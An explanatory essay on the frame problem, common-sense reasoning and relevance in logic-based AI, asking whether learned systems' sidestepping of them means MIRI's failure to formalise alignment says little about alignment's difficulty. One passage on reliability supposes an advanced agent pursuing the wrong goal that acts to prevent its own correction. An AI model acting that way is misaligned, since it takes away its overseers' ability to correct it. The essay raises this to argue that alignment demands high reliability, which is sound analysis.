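# Hard formal problems in AI that learned systems got around, and whether alignment is another

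## Three ways a problem can resist formal treatment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American nonprofit that works on the risks of AI systems more capable than people. According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded it in 2000 to bring about such systems as quickly as possible. Around 2003 it turned to the problem now called alignment, which is getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend. From 2013 its main research was agent foundations, also known as highly reliable agent design, which sought formal theories of reasoning, decision and goals for advanced agents. An agent is any system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. For instance, MIRI's researchers wanted a mathematical account of how a program should reason about its own choices.

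MIRI's leaders later lost confidence in two of their research efforts. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that a project begun in 2017 had "largely failed". That project, which was separate from agent foundations, sought a new basis for AI that people could align, without depending on the machine-learning methods behind current systems. MIRI (2024) announced in June of that year that the agent foundations team was leaving to continue independently, because AI had advanced so fast that Soares and Yudkowsky no longer expected significant results from such work "within the relevant timeframes". Their judgement leaves open whether the work could succeed with more time.

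Soares did not claim to know whether this record shows that alignment is hard or only that MIRI took the wrong approach. He gave three possible causes for the failure of the 2017 project: poor execution, the inherent difficulty of the domain, and flaws in the underlying theory. The history of AI gives some reason to take the last seriously. For decades researchers tried to state exactly what an action leaves unchanged, what everyone knows about daily life, and how the words of a sentence fit together. Programs trained on data later did much of the practical work without any such statement. Some people infer that MIRI's failure to formalise alignment is weak evidence of how hard alignment is. Others reply that alignment requires more reliability than parsing a sentence does.

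### Logic-based AI and learned systems

Logic-based AI, which the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in the late 1950s, tries to build intelligence from explicit sentences and rules of inference. A programmer writes down facts ("this train leaves from platform 4") and general rules ("every train from platform 4 goes to Leeds"), and a reasoning procedure derives what follows ("this train goes to Leeds"). If the sentences are true and the rules of inference are sound, every conclusion is true. Anyone can inspect the steps. A programmer can add a new fact as a new sentence without changing the rest of the program, but somebody has to supply all the sentences.

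A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers, called parameters, that are fitted to data. A large language model has billions of them. Training starts from arbitrary values, then repeatedly compares the system's outputs with examples and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. People write the training procedure and choose the examples, but nobody writes the rules that the finished system follows, and the trained parameters can't be read as rules. A language model produces text one word or word fragment at a time, each chosen according to what tends to follow the words so far.

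### What can block a formal treatment

Treating a problem formally means stating it in logic or mathematics so exactly that someone can derive a solution or prove one correct. Sorting a list of numbers is an easy case. The output must contain the same numbers as the input, in ascending order. That sentence is a complete specification of what the program must do, and a programmer can prove that a sorting method meets it for every possible list.

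Many problems in AI resist this, and "formally intractable" is the usual shorthand. The phrase covers three different situations, which call for different remedies.

#### No adequate statement is known

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, both researchers at MIRI, discuss a small example in *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of the world they act on. An agent may take a five-dollar note or a ten-dollar note, and it cares only about money. The textbook method is to work out the expected payoff of each action, given that the agent takes it, and to pick the action with the highest. For the ten-dollar note, with A for the action and U for the payoff, the calculation is:

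E[U | A = 10] = Σ u · P(U = u and A = 10) / P(A = 10)

Now suppose the agent knows its own program well enough to foresee that it will take the five. Then P(A = 10) is zero, so the formula divides by zero and gives no value for the better option. Making the agent slightly uncertain about its action avoids the division by zero, but *Embedded Agency* points out that the resulting estimates may still be unreasonable.

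The right answer to this puzzle is obvious, but nobody has a satisfactory general definition of "what would happen if I took the ten" for an agent that can predict itself. More broadly, Demski and Garrabrant write that they cannot yet say what optimisation is "even in theory" for an agent inside its own environment. A faster computer would not help, because nobody can specify what it should compute.

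#### The statement exists, but nobody can compute the answer

One exactly defined problem is to decide whether a formula over yes-or-no variables, such as "(A or B) and (not A or C)", can be made true by some choice of values. Checking a proposed choice is quick, but finding one by trial and error may take 2ⁿ attempts for n variables. For 300 variables that is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Cleverer methods exist, but nobody has found one that is fast on every formula. "Fast" here means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

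This puzzle, called satisfiability, is the standard example of an NP-hard problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked quickly. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. NP-hardness describes only a problem's hardest inputs. Engineers routinely run satisfiability programs on chip design formulas with very large numbers of variables, because formulas that arise in practice tend to have structure that a program can exploit.

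A problem is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly for every input, however long it runs. The classic example, which Alan Turing gave in 1936, is deciding whether an arbitrary program will eventually stop. Suppose some program H always got this right. One could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of what H predicts, looping forever if H predicts that D will stop and stopping if H predicts that D will loop. H would then be wrong about D, so no such H can exist.

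A theory of intelligence can have the same problem. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an agent that considers every computable environment it might be in and chooses actions with high expected reward across them. Under some assumptions, it provably does reasonably well in all of those environments. But AIXI is uncomputable, so no machine can run it. Demski and Garrabrant still value it. They write that AIXI gives them a real understanding of how an agent separate from its environment works, and that they want the same understanding of an agent inside its environment. On their view, an exact statement can be worth having for the insight alone, so formal work that leads to no product has not necessarily failed.

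#### The knowledge cannot be written down

Here the logic works, and the computation may too, but the sentences the logic needs are missing. *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence* (Choi, 2022) illustrates this with a drawing by the psychologist Roger Shepard of two monsters in a tunnel. Viewers immediately see one monster chasing the other, and take the chaser to be hostile and the other to be afraid, although the two faces are identical. They infer this story from background knowledge, and would drop it if they learned that the monsters were practising a dance.

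To draw these inferences by logic, a program would need hand-written rules about running, pursuit, fear and facial expression, with exceptions for dances, races and games of tag. The next picture would need different rules. Choi observes that formal logic nearly always presupposes an "oracle" that supplies the right variables and rules in advance, and that no such oracle exists. Hand-written rules have repeatedly proved too narrow and brittle. In her view, attaching probabilities to them does not fix this. A probability can express doubt only about a rule somebody has written, so the rules nobody thought of would still be missing.

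A problem can resist formal treatment in more than one of these ways, and fixing one difficulty may create another. AIXI, for example, is stated exactly but is uncomputable. The distinction still matters because learning might help with each difficulty differently. Data can plausibly supply knowledge that is too extensive to write down. A learned system may do well on the cases that actually come up, even if the computation is infeasible in general. When nobody can state the problem, training needs some other sign of success, such as examples that people have labelled, and much then depends on whether people can recognise a right answer.

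### Solving a problem and sidestepping it

Perfect play in chess can be defined exactly by working backwards from finished games: a position is won for the player to move if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and so on back to the opening. The opening position therefore has a definite value, a win for one side or a draw. Nobody knows which, because there are far too many positions to work through. Yet chess programs have been able to beat world champions since the 1990s. They sidestep the formal problem, performing the task that motivated it without solving it. People who want a strong opponent therefore no longer need a solution, although one is still needed to determine whether White can force a win.

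Choi proposed a similar way to avoid the formal problem in everyday reasoning. A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-3 writes coherent paragraphs one word at a time, without listing and comparing all the sentences it might have written. She argued that a program could produce inferences about everyday scenes the same way, in ordinary language and without using logical formulas.

Whether a sidestep is good enough depends on how one measures success. Average-case performance is how often a system succeeds on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Worst-case performance is how it does on the input that is worst for it within a stated set. If ℓ(x) is 1 when the system errs on input x and 0 when it does not, the two measures of error are:

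average-case error = E[ℓ(x)], for x drawn from the distribution D

worst-case error = max ℓ(x), over all x in the set S

A spam filter that misjudges one message in a thousand has an average-case error of 0.001, which is excellent for most users. Its worst-case error is 1 if any message in the set fools it. The worst case hardly matters for ordinary mail, but a spammer who can send test messages will look for one that gets through and can then send it in bulk.

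The average error depends on the distribution D as well as on the system. If the mail in use differs from the mail in the test (distribution shift), the figure of 0.001 no longer applies. Even a low error rate can be too high for a job where a single error is unacceptable. If errors are independent, the chance that this filter gets a thousand messages in a row right is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

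### The comparison as an argument

The argument from the history of AI to alignment has several steps, and its critics do not all reject the same one. The steps are as follows.

1. Central problems of logic-based AI, among them the frame problem (stating what an action leaves unchanged), common sense and the grammar of natural language, resisted formal treatment for decades.
2. Learned systems later did much of the work that had motivated those problems, and their builders did not solve the formal problems first.
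3. So the failure to give a problem a formal treatment is weak evidence that the task behind it is hard for learned systems.
4. MIRI's formal problems are related to alignment as the older problems were related to everyday reasoning and language: one can do the practical task without solving them.
5. Learned systems can reach the degree of reliability that alignment needs.
6. So MIRI's failure to formalise alignment says little about how hard alignment is.

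The conclusion is only that one piece of evidence for the difficulty of alignment is weaker than it looks, not that alignment is easy. MIRI relies on that evidence in its own case. In its January 2024 update, MIRI said it was alarmed mainly because technical understanding of alignment falls far short of what the task probably requires, and added that progress had been small, "including at MIRI".

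Even without the history of AI, there are reasons to doubt how much the failure proves. *Some abstract, non-technical reasons to be non-maximally-pessimistic about AI alignment* argues that ten thousand failed attempts do not rule out a solution, and that one success would make them irrelevant. A reader who commented on MIRI's 2024 update estimated that perhaps ten to twenty people had ever formed original lines of attack on the problem, many of them with similar assumptions. If that estimate is roughly right, the failure is weak evidence that the problem is hard. It is also weak evidence that the problem resists formal treatment the way common sense did, since a much larger field tried for much longer to formalize common sense and failed.

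The first two premises are claims about history, and the phrase "much of the work" in the second does not specify which tasks were done, how well, or with what help from people. The step to the third premise rests on cases that people remember because learning succeeded in them, which would exclude any problem that defeated both logic and learning.

The kind of intractability matters for the fourth premise. The five-and-ten puzzle lacks an adequate statement, whereas Choi's monsters require more knowledge than anyone could write down. Success with the monsters may therefore not carry over to the puzzle, but this matters only if alignment in practice requires an answer to the puzzle.

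The reply about reliability applies to the fifth premise. A parser that misreads one sentence in twenty is still useful, because most of its errors do little harm and people can correct them. An advanced agent that pursues the wrong goal might act to prevent its own correction, and then its good average behaviour up to that point would be of little use.

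## The frame problem: stating what an action leaves unchanged

Lists of the problems that defeated logic-based AI usually begin with the frame problem, which McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. *The Frame Problem*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes a narrow version from a wide one. The narrow problem is how to state in logic what an action changes without also listing each thing it leaves unchanged. The wide problem, which philosophers took up later, is how anyone who acts can tell which of their beliefs the action bears on.

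Logicians largely solved the narrow version by formal means in the 1990s, so it is an awkward example of a problem that learned systems got around. The wide version fits the argument from the history of AI better.

### Effects and non-effects

McCarthy and Hayes used a notation called the situation calculus. A situation is the state of the whole world at one moment, and result(a, s) is the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s. A fact that can change carries its situation with it, so Colour(A, Red, S₀) means that object A is red in the starting situation S₀. To describe an action, a programmer writes down its effects. Painting and moving need one sentence each:

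Colour(x, c, result(Paint(x, c), s))

Position(x, p, result(Move(x, p), s))

An object has colour c after someone paints it c, and it is at place p after someone moves it to p.

Suppose A starts out red and in the house. Someone paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anybody would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only the second half follows from the two sentences. They give the effect of moving on an object's position, and they don't rule out that moving A also changed its colour. The obvious remedy is to add the missing non-effects, which go by the name of frame axioms:

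Colour(x, c, s) → Colour(x, c, result(Move(x, p), s))

Position(x, p, s) → Position(x, p, result(Paint(x, c), s))

McCarthy and Hayes ran into the difficulty while trying to prove that one person could get through to another by looking up a telephone number and dialling it. The proof failed until they assumed that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number.

A world with M actions and N properties has M × N pairs of an action and a property, and each pair needs a frame axiom unless the action changes the property. If there are 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes five properties, then 99,500 of the 100,000 pairs need frame axioms. A computer can easily store that many, but somebody has to write and check them. Logic-based AI was attractive because a programmer could add a fact by adding one sentence, but adding an action also requires almost a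 thousand frame axioms.

Frame axioms are also false in some cases. Moving an object usually does not change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does.

### Defaults and the Yale shooting problem

People assume that an action leaves a property as it was unless there is evidence that it changes it. AI researchers call this rule of thumb the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic can't express it, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of sentences still follows when more sentences are added. A conclusion drawn from a rule of thumb may have to be withdrawn when new information arrives. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who typically meets his advisor on Thursdays. He expects a meeting next Thursday, but drops the expectation if he learns that the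 advisor will be out of town. Writing the exceptions into the rule doesn't help much, because the list has no end and the program would have to prove that none of them holds before it could conclude anything.

Researchers therefore developed nonmonotonic logics, in which a new sentence can cancel an old conclusion. McCarthy's was circumscription. He introduced a predicate Ab(f, a, s), meaning that fact f is abnormal with respect to action a in situation s, and replaced all the frame axioms with a single law:

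Holds(f, s) ∧ ¬Ab(f, a, s) → Holds(f, result(a, s))

Under this law, a fact that holds before an action also holds afterwards unless it is abnormal with respect to that action. The law alone doesn't let us conclude that any particular fact persists, because no sentence establishes which cases are normal. Circumscription fills this gap by changing what counts as a conclusion. A model of a set of sentences is a way the world could be that makes all of them true. In classical logic, a conclusion must be true in every model, but under circumscription a conclusion need only be true in the minimal models. A model is minimal if no other model has the same abnormal cases minus one or more. The aim is to count nothing as abnormal unless the sentences require it.

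Hanks and McDermott, who were both at Yale, tried this on a very short story. A person, whom later writers call Fred, is alive in situation S₀. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots him, which produces situations S₁, S₂ and S₃. The axioms are:

1. Fred is alive in S₀.
2. The gun is loaded after anyone loads it.
3. If someone shoots while the gun is loaded, Fred is dead afterwards, and his being alive is abnormal with respect to that shot.
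4. Facts persist unless they are abnormal (the law above).

No axiom gives waiting any effect, so Fred should die. We can build the model everyone has in mind by working forward from S₀. Nothing forces Fred's being alive to be abnormal with respect to loading, so he is alive in S₁, and by axiom 2 the gun is loaded. Nothing forces an abnormality during the wait either, so in S₂ he is still alive and the gun is loaded. Axiom 3 then makes the shot abnormal, and Fred is dead in S₃.

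We can instead start from the end and assume that Fred's being alive is normal with respect to the shot, so he survives it. By axiom 3, the gun can't have been loaded in S₂, or his being alive would have been abnormal with respect to the shot. But the gun was loaded in S₁, so its being loaded must have been abnormal with respect to the wait, which means that it became unloaded while nothing was happening.

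| Situation | Intended model | Unwanted model |
|---|---|---|
| S₁, after loading | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | Fred alive, gun loaded | Fred alive, gun unloaded |
| S₃, after shooting | Fred dead | Fred alive |
| The one abnormality | being alive, with respect to the shot | being loaded, with respect to the wait |

Each model has exactly one abnormal case. A model with none is impossible, because the gun would then stay loaded through the wait and axiom 3 would make the shot abnormal. Both models are therefore minimal, and only what is true in both counts as a conclusion. Circumscription thus yields only that Fred is dead or alive.

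The same thing happened in two other nonmonotonic logics that Hanks and McDermott tested. Yoav Shoham and Vladimir Lifschitz had each already proposed a repair that favours models in which abnormal events come as late as possible, and this picks out the right model of the story. Hanks and McDermott objected that this preference is only sometimes right, since after a wait of several years one would no longer expect the gun to be loaded. They also objected that in each case researchers had to work out the right conclusions first and then look for an axiom that produced them. The axioms, they wrote, would usually end up as "hopefully harmless decorations to the actual theory". The following year McDermott (1987) drew mostly negative conclusions about the whole attempt to write common sense in logic, which he had long advocated.

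### How logicians solved the narrow problem

Some researchers, including Andrew Haas, Lenhart Schubert and Raymond Reiter, went back to classical logic (Lifschitz, *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default*). They proposed listing, for each property, all the actions that can change it. Schubert's *Monotonic Solution of the Frame Problem in the Situation Calculus* (1990) gives the example of a room in which a man, a robot and a cat are the only possible agents. If only painting or dyeing can change an object's colour, and nobody in the room painted or dyed anything, then every object has the colour it had before, and no frame axioms are needed to state that walking or carrying leaves colours unchanged.

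Reiter turned this idea into a general recipe in 1991. Take the property of the gun's being loaded, and add an action of unloading to the Yale story. The effects are:

a = Load → Loaded(result(a, s))

a = Unload → ¬Loaded(result(a, s))

Next, assume that the property can change only in these ways. If the gun went from unloaded to loaded, the action was Load, and if it went from loaded to unloaded, the action was Unload.

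¬Loaded(s) ∧ Loaded(result(a, s)) → a = Load

Loaded(s) ∧ ¬Loaded(result(a, s)) → a = Unload

These four sentences are together equivalent to a single one, the successor state axiom for Loaded:

Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = Load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ Unload)

To check this from left to right, suppose the gun is loaded after the action. Either it was unloaded before, in which case the action was Load, or it was loaded before, in which case the action was not Unload, since unloading would have left it unloaded. From right to left, loading leaves the gun loaded by the first sentence, and a gun that was loaded stays loaded under anything but Unload by the last. For any property F, the recipe gives:

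F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

Here γ⁺ describes the conditions under which an action makes F true, and γ⁻ those under which it makes F false. If F is the property that Fred is alive, γ⁺ is empty because no action can bring him back to life, and γ⁻ is "the action is Shoot and the gun is loaded". Waiting neither loads nor unloads the gun, so it is still loaded in S₂ and Fred is dead in S₃. This rules out the second model, and the logic stays monotonic throughout. A world with 1,000 properties needs 1,000 successor state axioms in place of 99,500 frame axioms, though each successor state axiom gets longer as more actions affect its property.

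Reiter's title called this "a simple solution (sometimes)". It works only under certain assumptions. Whoever writes the axioms must know every way in which each property can change. Actions with different names must be different actions, or waiting could be the same action as unloading. No action may make a property both true and false. Actions must also have definite outcomes, which excludes tossing a coin, and they must come one at a time, with no indirect effects that the axioms leave out. The first assumption replaces the law of inertia. If someone later remembers the pot of paint, earlier conclusions are not withdrawn automatically, and a programmer has to rewrite the axiom for colour.

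The axioms still leave a program with a lot of computation. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) separates the representational frame problem, which successor state axioms solve, from the inferential frame problem, which they don't. To work out the complete new situation after a single action, a program must apply all 1,000 axioms, even if the action changed only two properties. Thielscher instead used a different kind of axiom, which computes the new state from the old one by changing only the affected facts.

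A second solution kept the defaults. In 1980 Reiter had proposed the frame default, which lets us conclude that a property still holds after an action if it held before and it is consistent to assume that it still does. Most researchers thought that the Yale story had discredited this rule too, but Lifschitz points out that Hanks and McDermott had tested a default about abnormality, not Reiter's rule.

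Researchers later found that the way effects are written matters. If "shooting a loaded gun kills Fred" is an ordinary implication, one can also reason backwards from Fred's survival to an unloaded gun, and the unwanted model depends on that step. A one-way rule of inference permits only the step from the loaded gun to the death, so the gun stays loaded by default and Fred dies. The programming language Prolog uses one-way rules of this kind, and in 1987 two researchers showed that Prolog programs correspond closely to theories with defaults. By 2001 engineers had built the frame default into a program that checked whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre in space after several parts of its control system had failed.

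The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Lifschitz and Murray Shanahan's 1997 book *Solving the Frame Problem* for its verdict that the technical problem is "more-or-less solved". Reiter's axiom came roughly twenty years after the problem was first stated. About four years before the axiom, in 1987, the flagship method had failed and a prominent researcher had abandoned the formal approach, so an observer might reasonably have concluded that the problem would never be solved formally. This history gives people a reason to discount MIRI's failure, since formal work that looks stuck sometimes succeeds. It doesn't support the reason they usually give, that learning made the formal solution unnecessary.

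### Indirect effects and endless preconditions

Two related problems have been harder to solve. The first, the ramification problem, concerns indirect effects. When a robot lifts a cup, a spoon lying in the cup moves too. Listing each indirect effect under each action would bring back the long lists that Reiter's axioms had removed. It is better to state once that a container's contents move with it, and derive the spoon's new position from that rule. But then the effects of lifting are no longer all listed in one place, and the assumption that somebody has listed every cause of change fails. According to Lifschitz, the Shuttle programmers chose the frame default for this reason. Flipping a switch directly changed only the state of the switch, and the further effects followed from rules about how the control system worked. Reiter's method is hard to extend to such cases.

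The qualification problem concerns an action's preconditions. Dialling someone's number connects the caller unless the page with the number is missing from the directory, somebody has inked the number out, the telephone company misprinted it, the exchange is down, or the other person has suddenly fallen ill. McCarthy and Hayes gave a similar list in 1969 and remarked that anyone could keep extending it. Defaults help here too, because the program can assume that the call goes through unless some known fact prevents it. But this covers only obstacles that the program already has a sentence about, so it doesn't help a programmer who never thought of misprints. Both the frame problem and the qualification problem return whenever someone writes a formal model of the world to check an AI system's plans against.

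### The problem of relevance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took up the frame problem in 1978 and asked how a creature with many beliefs can keep them roughly true as it acts. In a later essay he imagined three robots, each of which has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first robot knows that the bomb is on the same trolley as the battery, but it pulls the trolley out without working out that the bomb will come too. The second robot is designed to deduce the consequences of its plans before acting. It has proved that removing the trolley won't change the colour of the walls, and is working on a proof about the turning of the trolley's wheels, when the bomb goes off. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, but it also runs out of time because it has thousands of irrelevant ones to identify and ignore.

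Successor state axioms don't help the second and third robots. The axioms let a robot derive that the walls keep their colour, but it shouldn't be thinking about the walls at all. In practice, most logic-based programs adopted what McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. They change the facts that an action is known to affect and leave the rest of the database unexamined. This is fast, but it misses the effect on the spoon in the cup unless someone anticipated it.

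Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who believed that thinking is computation over sentence-like representations, didn't accept this as an answer. He asked how a robot could know that it had revised every belief that needed revising, which it must know before it can safely leave the rest alone. He called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". He thought it was hard because anything a person knows can turn out to be relevant to anything else, as when a fact from one scientific field settles a question in another. A fast index doesn't remove the difficulty. A search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second, but only after someone thinks to search for the two together.

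Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, argued that rules for relevance could never be completed. The empty shelf behind the cup matters when the robot is cleaning the cupboard but not when it is making tea, so the program must first identify the context. But it can recognise a context only by its relevant features, and those depend on a wider context, which it must recognise in turn. Dreyfus thought classical AI had succeeded in domains, such as chess, where people had fixed the relevant facts in advance.

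McDermott replied that people don't meet Fodor's standard either. Novice chess players overlook consequences of their moves even though they can see the whole board. A robot that usually updates the right beliefs is doing what people do. This defence is reasonable if the aim is good average-case performance. Fodor answered that it doesn't resolve his question, because a robot with limited time must stop checking for consequences at some point, and pointing to human limits doesn't explain where.

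Fodor also objected to the law of inertia itself, the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is switched on. Turning off the fridge then changes an astronomical number of things at once, since every particle in the universe stops being a fridgeon. The law is true only for a sensible choice of properties, and no axiom of the situation calculus specifies which properties to use. The programmers choose them when they decide which properties the program has terms for.

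The two versions of the problem therefore differ in kind. The narrow one needed an adequate statement, which researchers eventually found. The wide one is hard for at least two reasons. Nobody knows how to define relevance in general, and nobody could write down all the knowledge that seems necessary to judge it.

### What a language model does instead

A language model has no database of sentences for a programmer to keep up to date. It computes the next word from all the text so far. In the usual design, for each position in the text, the network assigns a numerical weight to every earlier position and combines information from those positions in proportion to the weights. It repeats this through many layers. The parameters that determine the weights are set by training on examples, so they encode which parts of a text are relevant to which without anyone having chosen them individually.

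A program with frame axioms can state an action's effects easily, but its database fills up with statements of what the action leaves unchanged. A language model can do without much of this because the earlier text is still available to it, but it has to work out which of the old sentences are out of date. If a story mentions a blue teapot on the first page, that sentence is still in the text on the tenth, and nothing has to carry the teapot's colour forward from one action to the next. The sentence that puts the cup in the cupboard is also still there, even though the robot has since taken the cup out.

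Some of the philosophical objections lose their force against a language model. Fodor worried that a robot could not examine everything it knows every time it moves. A language model does something close to that with its input text at every word, and fast hardware makes this practical. Dreyfus was troubled by a regress in which a system needs rules to identify a context before it can apply the rules for that context, but a language model does not have to identify contexts by rule. And since people wrote its training text, it learned from descriptions in terms of colours and places, and rarely in contrived terms such as Fodor's "fridgeon".

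Fodor's main question, how a thinker determines what is relevant, is still open. Saying that the trained weights do it doesn't answer him so long as nobody can say in general terms what the weights compute. A model also can't establish that it has taken every relevant fact into account. Some philosophers have argued that the frame problem arises for neural networks as well. Dreyfus judged an earlier way around the problem similarly. Rodney Brooks had built robots that reacted directly to their surroundings and stored no description of them. Dreyfus wrote that they "finesse rather than solve" the frame problem, because they responded only to fixed features of the environment. Language models respond to much more than that, but experiments are needed to determine whether they pick out what matters in most situations. If they do, they have sidestepped the relevance problem, and Fodor was wrong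 to think that no computation could determine what is relevant.

### Tests on actions and change

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, turned the wide version of the frame problem into a single prompt. The model is a guide in a city where ten things are happening, including children playing in a square, a broken-down car, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, late trains, and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model must decide which of the ten facts affect the route and then propose a route. The prompt also adds that a path near the café has closed and that the visitor wants to take a train to a museum afterwards, so the late trains matter much more.

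Thirteen models answered the prompt five times each, without examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked each answer out of 60 on six criteria. OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, 53.6, followed by GPT-4o itself with 47.0, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 44.6 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 41.0. The best of the small open models averaged 28, and one of them scored zero every time.

These scores are weak evidence about how well models judge relevance. GPT-4o was both a tested model and the only marker, and Oka reports no human marks or answers for comparison. There was no map, so no route was right or wrong, and models earned marks for explanations that sounded sensible. Training to follow instructions raised one small model's score from 5.4 to 27.8, which suggests the score partly reflects whether a model answers the question at all. Most importantly, the prompt lists the ten candidate facts,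 whereas Dennett's robots had to find the one that mattered among everything they knew. Dreyfus's complaint about domains with a fixed set of relevant facts applies here as much as to chess.

Wu and Liu (2025), in *ProRAC*, used problems with definite answers, set in small artificial worlds of stacked blocks, trucks and crates. A typical problem gives the starting state and a series of actions in English, and asks whether certain statements are true at the end. On an easy set with at most five actions, GPT-4o scored between 89 and 97 per cent when it read the problem and answered directly. On a harder set with up to 19 actions, it got 74 per cent of the questions about the overall state right in a world of depots and crates. In another world, it got 45.5 per cent of the questions about effects right, no better than guessing between true and false.

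Wu and Liu then made the models work step by step. Their method, ProRAC, first has the model extract the starting state, the actions and the question. It then calls the model again for each action, to check that the action is possible and write out the new state of every object. Finally, it has the model compare the last state with the question. With this method, GPT-4o's score rose from 74 to 95 per cent in the depots and from 45.5 to 91 per cent on the questions about effects. DeepSeek-V3 reached 100 per cent in several categories. The scores of GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, often fell. GPT-4o's score on overall state also fell, from 80 to 53 per cent, in a world whose starting state spells out every connection between locations.

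The gains came from restoring something like a logic-based program's database. ProRAC keeps an explicit state and updates it one action at a time. Because the model writes out every object after every action, it must copy each unchanged fact correctly each time. Wu and Liu found that it sometimes didn't, and they matched most of the typical mistakes to the classical problems. Models changed the state of objects that an action didn't affect, or failed to change objects that it did, which is the frame problem. A model moved a block off another block but missed that the lower block was now clear, which is a ramification. Models, especially GPT-4o-mini, also invented preconditions and judged possible actions impossible, which Wu and Liu link to the qualification problem.

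They don't report how common each mistake was. They also found wrong answers in the harder test set and corrected those they noticed, but couldn't check every answer. The models in both studies date from spring 2025 or earlier, so the scores don't show how well systems perform in late 2026. The kinds of mistake are more informative than the rates. A program that applies correct successor state axioms never changes a crate's colour by accident, whether the plan has 19 steps or 19,000. But a person has to write the axioms, and ProRAC required similar work. For each of its artificial worlds, Wu and Liu described every action's preconditions and effects by hand, in English instead of logic.

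## Common sense: writing down what everyone knows

Wu and Liu could describe every action by hand because their worlds contained little besides blocks, trucks and crates. Everyday life involves far more facts, and people rarely state them. Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* gives the example of a man who goes to a restaurant, orders a steak and leaves a big tip. Readers know that he ate the steak, although no sentence mentions eating. To reach that conclusion by logic, a program needs the unstated facts about restaurants in writing, and for decades some researchers tried to write down facts of this kind.

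### From a trip to the airport to a physics of everyday life

McCarthy made the original proposal in *Programs with Common Sense*, which he presented in 1958 and published the next year. He described a program called the advice taker, which would receive facts as sentences of logic and deduce what to do. In his example, a man is sitting at his desk at home and wants to get to the airport. The program has facts such as these:

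at(I, desk)

at(desk, home)

at(car, home)

at(home, county)

at(airport, county)

It also has a few rules. If x is at y and y is at z, then x is at z. A person can walk between any two places in a walkable area, such as the home. A person at the car can drive it between any two places in a drivable area, such as the county. The program deduces that the man is at home and that he can walk to the car and then drive to the airport. For McCarthy, a program had common sense if it could deduce for itself a wide enough range of immediate consequences from what it was told and what it already knew.

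The example takes about a dozen sentences, which don't cover flat tyres or lost keys. Hayes, who had written about the frame problem with McCarthy, thought such small examples taught researchers little, because anyone can adjust a dozen axioms until they give the right answer. In his *Naive Physics Manifesto* of 1978, he proposed to formalise much of what ordinary people know about objects, space, movement and liquids. He would use first-order logic, the standard logic of "every" and "some", and write the programs later.

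Writing down what everyone knows about liquids alone requires many decisions. A brick is still the same brick after someone moves it, but people can divide coffee between two cups, mix it with milk or spill it. Hayes allowed two ways of counting liquids as objects. The coffee in a cup is one object, which lasts as long as the cup holds any, and a particular quantity of coffee is another, which persists wherever it goes. He described events as "histories", meaning regions of space over a stretch of time. Pouring coffee, for instance, occupies the space between the pot and the cup for a few seconds.

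Not all logicists liked this scheme. *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986), an unsigned document in McCarthy's computer files that he probably wrote, argues that histories are a needless burden in most everyday reasoning. People usually have no measurements, no exact theory of the situation and no clear boundary around it. A formula from physics may help with one step. If you drop a barometer off a roof and time its fall, s = ½gt² gives the height of the building, but you need common sense to choose the formula and decide when to stop the watch. The document predicts that an adequate formalism will take years and "probably require a touch of genius".

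### McDermott's recantation and the replies

Hayes's proposal inspired a small group of researchers. In *A critique of pure reason*, McDermott (1987) explained why he had lost faith in their approach. He first set out the reasoning behind it, which was that intelligent programs need a great deal of knowledge, and that researchers should write this knowledge down before they write the programs. The notation for the knowledge needs a definite meaning, and the only developed theory of meaning was Alfred Tarski's, which explains a sentence by the situations that would make it true. A program should then draw conclusions from the sentences by deduction, since deduction never leads from true sentences to a false one.

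McDermott came to reject the last step because, he wrote, "very few interesting inferences are deductions". Someone who finds an empty soda cup concludes that somebody drank the soda, but this isn't a deduction, since somebody might have poured it away. People also act on plans that they couldn't prove will work. McDermott also asked whether a paper clip could serve as a key chain. That depends on whether the wire bends, fits through the hole in a key, and keeps the keys from slipping off. Separate theories of shapes and materials might contain every relevant fact, but a program would still have to connect the theories and find the few useful steps among countless valid ones.

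One defence was to add a metatheory, a further set of sentences about how to use the others. McDermott answered that a metatheory powerful enough to do this would itself be a program, so "we might as well admit that we are programming after all". If so, researchers could no longer hope to state what people know without also deciding how a program would use it.

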